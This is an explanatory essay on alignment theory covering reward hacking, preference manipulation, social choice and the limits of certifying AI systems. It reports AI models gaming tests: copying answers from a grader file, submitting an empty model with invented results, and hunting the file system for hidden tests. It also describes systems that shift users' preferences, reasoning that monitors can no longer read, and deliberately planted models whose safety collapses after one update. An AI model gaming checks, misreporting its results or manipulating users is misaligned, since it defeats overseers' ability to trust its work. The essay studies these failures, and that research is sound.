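| | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, and bedroom half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy favours the first policy although the second is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are hackable in this way unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

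The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. By adjusting its probabilities slightly, a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies a little in any direction the environment allows. If two weighted sums don't rank policies identically and neither is constant, then some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The policies before and after that shift make the pair hackable. For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

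The result is better for a finite list of policies, because every reward function then forms an unhackable pair with some different, non-constant one. This second function can be found by gradually changing the original into one that reverses the order of two policies. Some pair of policies must become equal before any order reverses, and the process can stop there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. But the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the proxy a developer has written may not be safe.

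The list can also be too short to be very useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This justifies replacing the reference policy with the proxy-optimal one, but it doesn't cover the policies a system might try in between.

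Skalse and colleagues also stress that calling a proxy reward "hackable" far from guarantees that it will be hacked. A proxy counts as hackable even if its disagreement with the true reward is tiny or harmless. For example, a dishwashing score ignores the good a robot could in theory do by solving climate change, but this is harmless because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers care about. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy obtained.

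### More tools, more policies

If a proxy is unhackable on a set of policies, it is also unhackable on any smaller set, but not necessarily on a larger one. Tools make the set larger. Suppose that a program has ten features and one test for each, and that developers score a coding agent by the number of tests that pass:

| | Tests passed | Features that work |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
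| Quick repair | 6 | 6 |
| Careful repair | 9 | 9 |
| Edit the tests | 10 | 0 |

If the agent can't edit the tests, the score is perfect, even if the agent chooses among the first three policies at random. With write access to the test folder, the highest-scoring policy is one of the two worst. The score and the developers' goal are the same in both cases. Removing write access solves this particular problem.

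Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that such problems must multiply as systems gain tools. They assume that every tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed share $\alpha$ of all pairs of tools adds another, so that with $T$ tools there are at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

aspects. With $\alpha = 1$, this is 55 aspects for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. If developers can afford five checks per tool, the share they can cover falls from 91% to 10%. Wang and Huang prove that the share tends to zero whenever the budget for checking grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

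This follows from the assumptions, but the quadratic growth is one of them. A single check can also cover several tools. For example, a test of whether a customer received the right parcel covers the stock database, the address lookup and the courier booking, without a separate test for each pair. Some of the unchecked aspects may also not matter. The argument is a good reason not to rely on a separate check for every interaction, but it doesn't establish that hacking gets worse with every new tool.

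Systems that plan ahead also have to predict what their tools will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for errors in these predictions. On a large enough set of policies, any model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment will rank some worse policy above a better one. Unlike with rewards, restricting the system to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that there is a safe model that differs from the real environment. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which the model can't cause errors larger than a chosen tolerance.

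### How often do systems hack their rewards?

None of these theorems implies a rate of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks with files and programming tools, and left shortcuts available. In one task, the model had to find certain entries in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the folder and copy the answers from a file meant for the grader. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file along with invented results.

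Rates of such behaviour ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but had much less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although other parts of their post-training also differed. Thaman ran each model on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. Some models with rates near zero also did worse on harder versions of the tasks.

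Simple restrictions, such as hiding the grader's files, reduced the rate by 87.7% without lowering the models' success at the tasks. One would expect this from the theory, since the restrictions shrink the set of policies without changing how policies are scored.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models behave similarly. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier models in November 2026 on coding problems they hadn't seen before, in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw storage behind that history, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where such searches worked. The restrictions kept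 the models from finding the answers, but a single overlooked file could have exposed one.

A score can also mislead when nobody looks for a loophole. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 large programs, some as ambitious as an operating system kernel. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, which check features one at a time. The agents did worse on hidden tests that combine the same features, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but some of it may come from ordinary bugs. In either case, a developer who trusted the visible tests would overestimate how well the programs work.

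### Changing the people who give the score

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with a reward as a special case of hacking. An agent that edits its tests moves into a state where the observed reward is too high, and a theorem about fixed rewards can still apply if the state includes the contents of the test files. But the edited tests give wrong readings in every later state, and the agent may be able to edit a second source of feedback. Everitt and colleagues' remedy requires a limit on the number of corrupt states, and a system with broad permissions can exceed that limit.

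Systems can influence their feedback in less obvious ways. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) points out that agents trained to do research with search tools also influence which sources developers later use to compute their reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a problem with training on people's comparisons of a model's own answers. Suppose a model's best-written answers also tend to promote a certain brand. People choose them for the writing, but their choices don't record the reason, so the reward model may learn to favour the brand too. Further training then reinforces the promotion without anyone having to persuade the raters of anything.

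If a system does change what people want, there may no longer be a single true reward to compare the score with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the first exposure earns the system −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates every further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total over $H$ steps of exposure is

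$$-100 + 100(H - 1),$$

which is positive from the third step on. The system does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for settings with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best the system can get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for instance, brings reward immediately, and the loss of trust comes later.

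They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a flaw in each:

- Counting Bob's final preferences gives the system even more reason to convert him, since his original objections no longer matter at all.
- Counting his initial preferences protects him if he starts out as he is now. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system tries to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.
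- Allowing only actions that every possible version of Bob would prefer to inaction is safe, but here it means that the system does nothing.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead to unhappy results without manipulation in the usual sense. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one.

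These small invented examples show what a system would have reason to do, not how often real systems do it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy. This seems sensible, but someone has to choose the baseline. A good piano teacher changes a pupil's taste in music a great deal, and a limit that prevented this would defeat the purpose of the lessons.

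### How much do people and machines have to tell each other?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) allows interaction from the start, so being able to ask questions doesn't by itself exempt a tool-using system from the result. The setting has $N$ agents, both people and machines, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. $D$ is the number of states that an objective can depend on, for example the possible combinations of a request and the tool results that follow it.

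Each objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the actual state and exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1 - \delta$.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Suppose they are discussing a change to a database. Alice puts its expected safety at 0.9. Rob has read the server logs and replies with 0.4. Alice can now rule out every state in which Rob would have given a different number, and she sends back a new estimate.

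Nayebi's most general lower bound states that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Twice as many objectives means twice as many bits, and twice as many agents means four times as many. This is less alarming than it may look. With 1,000 objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 166,000 bits if we ignore the constant factor, which is the length of a few pages of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state of the world needs its own.

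A stronger bound, which includes $D$, covers methods in which each bit changes the odds by a limited factor and the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way. These methods need on the order of $M N^2 [D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$ bits in the worst case, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. $D$ can easily be enormous, since 50 yes-or-no facts allow about $10^{15}$ states.

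Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement:

1. The agents pass their current estimates around the group. As long as they disagree, some message eventually surprises someone, who can then rule out more states.
2. After each round, the agents check whether one shared set of starting beliefs could explain what everyone now believes. For each objective, this happens after at most about $N^2 D$ messages.
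3. They adopt those shared beliefs and continue exchanging estimates until the remaining differences are small enough.

In total this takes on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages, even if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". The first term closely matches the stronger lower bound, so methods of that kind can't avoid the dependence on $D$.

These agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi's guarantee is far weaker for agents that must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. Even with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, it allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. This number is an upper bound, so agreement may take far fewer steps, but the guarantee is useless in practice.

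The paper's statement that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" rests mainly on a lower bound for sampling. In the worst case, two agents' beliefs differ only about one extremely rare state, and they need a number of samples exponential in $D$ to discover the difference. In a milder case, a system does something harmful in one run out of a million. Developers who check 100,000 runs at random have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. "Inevitable" therefore means that in a large enough space, any feasible amount of sampling leaves some states unchecked, and the reward may be wrong there. It doesn't mean that a system will find or exploit those states. Someone who suspects that deleting backups is dangerous can also test that directly, and Nayebi recommends concentrating on the parts of the space that matter most for safety.

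Critics have questioned how large $D$ is in practice. Whether Alice's database change is safe may depend on a few facts, such as whether there is a recent backup, rather than on every line of the logs. Others point out that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens supplies roughly $10^{15}$ bits, so human values could be very complicated and people might still need only a short message to point a model to them. Nayebi replies that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. This is true, but one critic answered that some bits are much easier to get than others, and the ones people have to supply themselves are usually the hardest to get.

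Nayebi suggests aiming for a small set of objectives that almost everyone accepts, above all that a system should let people correct it and switch it off. In follow-up work, these objectives take strict priority over the system's task. One critic doubted that strict priorities can work, since a system that is never quite certain about its first priority would never move on to the others. Nayebi answered that the safety objectives only test the system's next action and don't require long-range predictions. Whether anyone can train a system to treat them that way remains open.

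The model also leaves out the problem that Bob illustrates, because it fixes the agents' objectives and assumes they report their estimates honestly. Rob can change what Alice believes about the database but not what she wants from it. The two can also agree, in this sense, when both are wrong.

### When people want different things

In Nayebi's framework, the agents try to agree about shared objectives. People may also understand one another perfectly and still want different things. Suppose that three colleagues share an assistant that schedules their meetings:

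| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| Bilal | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| Chen | Evening | Morning | Noon |

Two of the three prefer morning to noon, two prefer noon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning, so majority voting produces a cycle.

Other methods have problems too, because Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all four conditions listed in *Representative Social Choice* (2024). The method must work for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always determine the group's.

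The standard proof uses the colleagues' rankings. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking always follows them when they agree. By the second condition, everyone together is decisive. The proof splits any decisive set into two parts and gives the first part Ada's ranking, the second part Bilal's and everyone else Chen's. Both parts prefer noon to evening, so the group ranking does too. If it puts noon above morning, it follows the second part against everyone else. Otherwise morning is at least level with noon and therefore above evening, which follows the first part against everyone else. By the third condition, the group ranking follows that part on those two options however people rank the others, and a further short argument extends this to all options. So one of the parts is decisive on its own. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, whom the group ranking always follows.

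*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a similar theorem applies even if the assistant only has to pick a single time. More searching and better memory don't help either, since Arrow's theorem already assumes that the assistant knows everyone's complete ranking. But the assistant can ask how much each person minds each time, which rankings don't show. Most people would think it relevant if an evening meeting meant Ada had to hire a babysitter while the others barely cared. The assistant then has to compare one person's inconvenience with another's, and people have a reason to exaggerate. The assistant can also suggest a fourth time that everyone likes.

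*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies impossibility theorems from ethics to AI. Some of these theorems concern populations of different sizes. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recounts, maximising total wellbeing implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Rules that avoid this tend to have other consequences that most people reject. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single precise objective, and explores objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain. This is reasonable advice for a system that helps set population policy, but it has little bearing on a scheduling assistant, whose decisions don't affect how many people will ever live.

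Developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many people, which raises the issue in a more ordinary form. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with different weights for each person. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. It can also depart from the majority's ranking when the majorities are consistent. This can happen because training usually minimises the total error over all comparisons, and getting a unanimous one wrong may reduce the error elsewhere.

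Unlike Arrow's result, this problem has a partial remedy. The 2024 paper adapts a different voting rule to restore guarantees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the standard method. With either approach, someone still has to choose which conditions matter. *Representative Social Choice* extends the analysis to systems trained on a sample of people's views on a sample of issues, and finds impossibility theorems like Arrow's for those systems too.

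### One user, and everyone else

If an assistant serves only one user, Ada, Arrow's theorem no longer matters. Copying her ranking satisfies three of its four conditions. The fourth requires that no single person always gets their way, which nobody would want when Ada is the only user. This is one attraction of the proposal in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026).

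The same paper warns that a system that knows a person's values and weaknesses is well placed to manipulate them. It might gradually shift what the person wants towards whatever suits its developer, while appearing only to follow the person's wishes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, which has led to calls to limit personalisation. Ada can also change her mind, as Jonas did about the stairs, and the assistant then has to decide which of her instructions to follow.

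Conflict with others returns as soon as the assistant acts. If it books the last table at a restaurant, someone else goes without. If it reschedules Ada's meeting for the morning, Bilal has to come in early, although he never gave the assistant feedback and its reward doesn't account for him. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment becomes a problem of social choice whenever a system's decisions affect more than one person. It derives methods that maximise total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on people's preferences about kidney allocation and food donations, among other things. These methods assume that the system can describe everyone's interests using the same list of features. For Ada's assistant, that would mean finding out how much an early start would inconvenience Bilal,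 which it could do by asking him.

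## Can anyone certify that an open, changing system is aligned?

Suppose Ada, Bilal and everyone else the scheduling assistant affects have agreed on what it should do. Someone still has to check that it will do this, ideally before it starts moving meetings. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can make such checks correctly for every program, and several researchers have concluded that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned.

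Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can prove that a particular system has a particular property, especially if they designed the system with the proof in mind. Nobody designed large language models this way, and researchers can't yet interpret a model's parameters well enough to make up for it. Testing the model's outputs is a poor substitute, because two models that give identical answers today can behave very differently after the same update.

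### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input, not on how the code is written. "Sometimes outputs a credit card number" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" isn't. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

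The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem. Take the credit card property. A program that runs forever without any output doesn't have it. Let $B$ be a program that does. To find out whether some program $p$ halts on input $x$, write a new program that works as follows:

1. Run $p$ on $x$ and discard the output.
2. Run $B$ on whatever input the user gave.

If $p$ halts, the new program behaves exactly like $B$, so it has the property. If $p$ runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step, so it lacks the property. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $p$ halts, and no program can work that out in every case. The same proof covers every other non-trivial semantic property. (If a program that runs forever has the property, as with "never outputs a credit card number", apply the proof to the opposite property and reverse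 the verdict.)

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final journal version 2021) applies this argument to machines far more intelligent than people. The paper describes a container that receives a program and its input, predicts whether the program will harm humans, and runs it only if it won't. The counterexample is a program that runs some Turing machine and then executes a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts, so no container can be right about every program.

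They then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain one. This step is weak because a system that can simulate any machine doesn't have to harm someone when the simulation ends. If it never harms anyone, "harmless" is the right verdict on every input, although no general method is guaranteed to show this. *On Controllability of AI* is sympathetic to the view that powerful AI is uncontainable, but notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

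The definition of containment is also demanding, because the container must allow everything harmless. A container that blocked every program it couldn't prove harmless would protect people just as well, but it would also block some useful programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to finding "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they halt. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, about 40 five-state machines were still unsolved, although each was far simpler than any AI system. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, using a collection of methods that each handled some of the machines. Six-state machines are still unsolved. The comparison therefore supports both sides, since people can settle hard cases one by one but may need decades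 even for tiny programs.

### Building a system so that someone can check it

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI system. They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, suppose a neural network estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The network could output 1.3, which isn't a probability. If engineers add a function that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, they can prove that the result always lies between 0 and 1 without understanding the network.

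The same method works for any property that a program (the judge) can evaluate from a single input and output. A filter runs the judge on each output and substitutes a safe default when the judge rejects it. This enforces the property at run time instead of predicting whether the system will satisfy it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

They also want AI systems to halt after a limited number of steps. If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, one can in principle test all $2^L$ inputs, but this requires both conditions. For example, a program with no limit on input length could take a number $n$, run another program $p$ for $n$ steps, and do harm if $p$ has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them only if $p$ runs forever, and whether $p$ runs forever is undecidable in general.

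Agents make certification harder. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a language model with a limit on its output always halts, but an agent that keeps calling the model may not. A counter that stops the whole agent after a set number of steps restores the guarantee that it halts. However, the judge approved only single outputs of the model, and a sequence of approved outputs can still be harmful. Copying a password into a notes file may be harmless, and so may publishing a notes file, but doing the first and then the second leaks the password.

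Alfonseca and colleagues thought that formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) was too restricted to help with a superintelligence. The research page of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible "at a much larger scale". Verification is most useful for conventional software, such as the harness code that decides which files an agent may open. A proof about that code can show that an agent never opens a forbidden file, but not that the agent gives good advice about the files it does open.

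### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment means good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it finishes in polynomial time.

A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that approves everything is complete and fast, but useless. One that checks only a limited region of inputs can be sound and fast, but has to withhold a certificate for the rest. One that examines every case can be sound and complete for some kinds of network, but may take exponential time.

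Agarwal bases the result on two barriers. The semantic barrier comes from computational limits on verification. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for programs that can perform any computation. For ordinary feedforward neural networks, verification is NP-hard, so no fast verifier can be both sound and complete unless P equals NP. The statistical barrier is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might give the same answers as an aligned one on all of them.

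A very small example illustrates the statistical barrier. Each system takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has a threshold $\theta$:

$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means that $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't:

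| | Output for 0.02 | Output for 0.05 | Output for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0.04$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta = 0.06$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that gap gets identical answers from both, so it must either approve both, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete. Agarwal also proves that for any $n$ test inputs, some alignment limit makes a sound verifier wrongly reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide. With tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the limit at 0.05, a sound verifier rejects every aligned system with a threshold above 0.

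### A verifier that reads the threshold

If the verifier in the example can see $\theta$, it only has to compare $\theta$ with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast.

Agarwal's definition of a verifier allows white-box verification, where the verifier can read the system's code and parameters, because the verifier receives the system itself as input. But the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that two systems with the same answers must get the same verdict, which is true only if the verifier has nothing but the answers. The theorem therefore applies only to black-box verification, where the verifier has access only to inputs and outputs. Agarwal's claim that a verifier with unlimited computing power would still face the statistical barrier is also right only in the black-box case.

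Even a black-box verifier can do much better here than the proof suggests. If it knows that the limit is 0.05, it can test that input. An output of 1 proves that the threshold is below 0.05. If the verifier rejects every system that outputs 0, its only mistake is to reject a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05, which is aligned. The large gaps appear because the proof sets the limit after the verifier has chosen its tests.

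In more realistic cases, the verifier doesn't know where to look. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a certain 16-digit number. At a million tests per second, trying every number would take more than 300 years. If an ordinary program had this flaw, someone reading the code might find the number within minutes.

White-box verification of neural networks faces the semantic barrier instead. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units output zero, the network is a linear formula. But 32 units allow up to $2^{32}$ combinations, or about four billion, and the verifier may have to consider a large share of them. Existing tools can handle moderately sized networks because most cases are much easier than the worst one.

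A faster method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the range each unit's value can lie in. This is sound but often too cautious. For example, it gives $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1 when $x$ lies between 0 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region, but not 64% or more.

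Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier. But interval bound propagation works from the network's parameters and doesn't test individual inputs, so a shortage of tests can't explain the failure. The network was also only 95% accurate, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square. If it does, the verifier's failure to certify the whole region was the correct result.

### Finite models and growing memories

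Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A deployed language model has a context of limited length and calculates with limited precision, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and Agarwal agrees that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Checking every input is still impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5{,}000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The NP-hardness result still applies, although it too describes a whole class of networks and doesn't prove that any particular network is hard to verify.

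An agent can also store information outside the model. Qiao and colleagues proved that a loop of transformers with a memory and simple tools can reproduce any Turing machine, so Rice's theorem applies again to agents whose memory can grow without limit. Real disks are finite, but as with the halting problem, they have far too many possible states for a verifier to check. Limiting the agent to 50 steps helps more because it rules out long computations by the model, though any of those steps may still call a large program or return an unexpected web page.

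*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that finiteness doesn't make Melo and colleagues' proposal workable. A verifier can in principle check everything about one fixed finite system, but this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem becomes undecidable again when one verifier must cover all finite systems.

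The undecidability comes from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A Turing machine's run can be recorded in a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. A list of logical conditions can require that the grid starts correctly, that each row follows from the one before, and that the machine halts in some row. A finite grid can satisfy these conditions only if the machine halts. So a program that could decide, for every such list, whether any finite grid satisfies it would solve the halting problem.

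This correctly answers anyone who thinks finite hardware makes general verification possible, but it has less force against a certificate for one product. The theorem concerns finite systems of every size. If an operator caps an agent's memory, the problem becomes decidable, though still enormous. Engineers can also prove some things for every size at once. For example, they have proved that particular sorting programs work on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single method can settle every question of this kind.

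### What researchers can read inside a model

The threshold was easy to read because it was a single number with a known meaning. A large language model has a vast number of parameters with no assigned meanings. Interpretability researchers try to determine what a model's parameters and internal activity represent, which is the most direct way to make white-box access useful.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand models' mechanisms completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text was progressing better. Anthropic was building monitors based on these tools, but the team didn't consider the tools reliable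 enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These tools are becoming more important because black-box monitoring may get worse. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

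Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

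Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, finding a hidden trigger could become much easier, but that still wouldn't amount to a certificate. An engineer can understand every part of a bridge design without proving that the bridge will survive every possible load. To certify a model, a verifier would have to prove something about how all the neurons act together on every input. For now, white-box access to a large model can reveal some problems that tests miss, but it can't establish that there are none.

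### Identical today, different after an update

Developers keep training their models after release, and some systems adjust their parameters while in use. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests can't guarantee that a model will stay aligned after even one such update.

A tiny network shows why. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. One version has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, and another has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return every input unchanged, so no test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 1.1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the measure of error, the results are:

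| | Weights before | Output for 1 before | Weights after | Output for 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unbalanced | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The balanced network moves slightly towards the target, while the unbalanced one shoots far past it.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with large weight matrices. They replace two consecutive layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so the network computes the same function, but it responds differently to training. Under mild conditions, for any forbidden answer and any training data, even entirely harmless data, they can choose $A$ so that one training step on that data makes the network give that answer. In a two-page summary, they add that a layer with $h$ hidden units can conceal up to $h - 1$ forbidden answers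 at once, all of which appear after a single update.

They also built language models with this weakness on purpose. Before the update, their version of Llama-3.2-3B did about as well as the original on tests of safety, honesty and privacy. They then trained it for one step on 32 harmless examples:

| | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 95% | 9% | 92% |
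| Correct answers to trivia questions | 55% | 6% | 55% |
| Score on private facts it should withhold | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The same updates hardly changed the original model's safety score. The weakness depended on the data, since one step on mathematics problems did little damage (last column).

Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models like this. Their language models also didn't behave exactly like the originals, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. The result matters most when a model's supplier might be dishonest or an attacker might have tampered with the model. But milder versions occur without anyone planning them. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples broke its safety training.

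A white-box verifier can do more because it can inspect the weights, and in the tiny network it would see that 10 and 0.1 are unbalanced. A developer who knows what the update will be can also apply it to a copy and test the copy before release. This requires a new round of tests for every update, and it isn't possible if the system learns from its users with no pause for testing.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a related theorem about systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. The proof is much like that of Rice's theorem. It starts with a safe program $q$ that becomes unsafe when rewritten. Given any program $p$, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a new program that first runs $p$ and then behaves like $q$. If $p$ halts, the rewrite makes the new program unsafe. If $p$ never halts,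 the new program never does anything, and the theorem assumes that rewriting such a program doesn't change its safety status.

One of the theorem's conditions is that programs that behave the same before the rewrite must also behave the same as each other after it. The tiny network violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary training. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this doesn't follow. If the software around an agent blocks all network access and the agent can't modify that software, the guarantee that it won't access the network holds whatever the agent learns.

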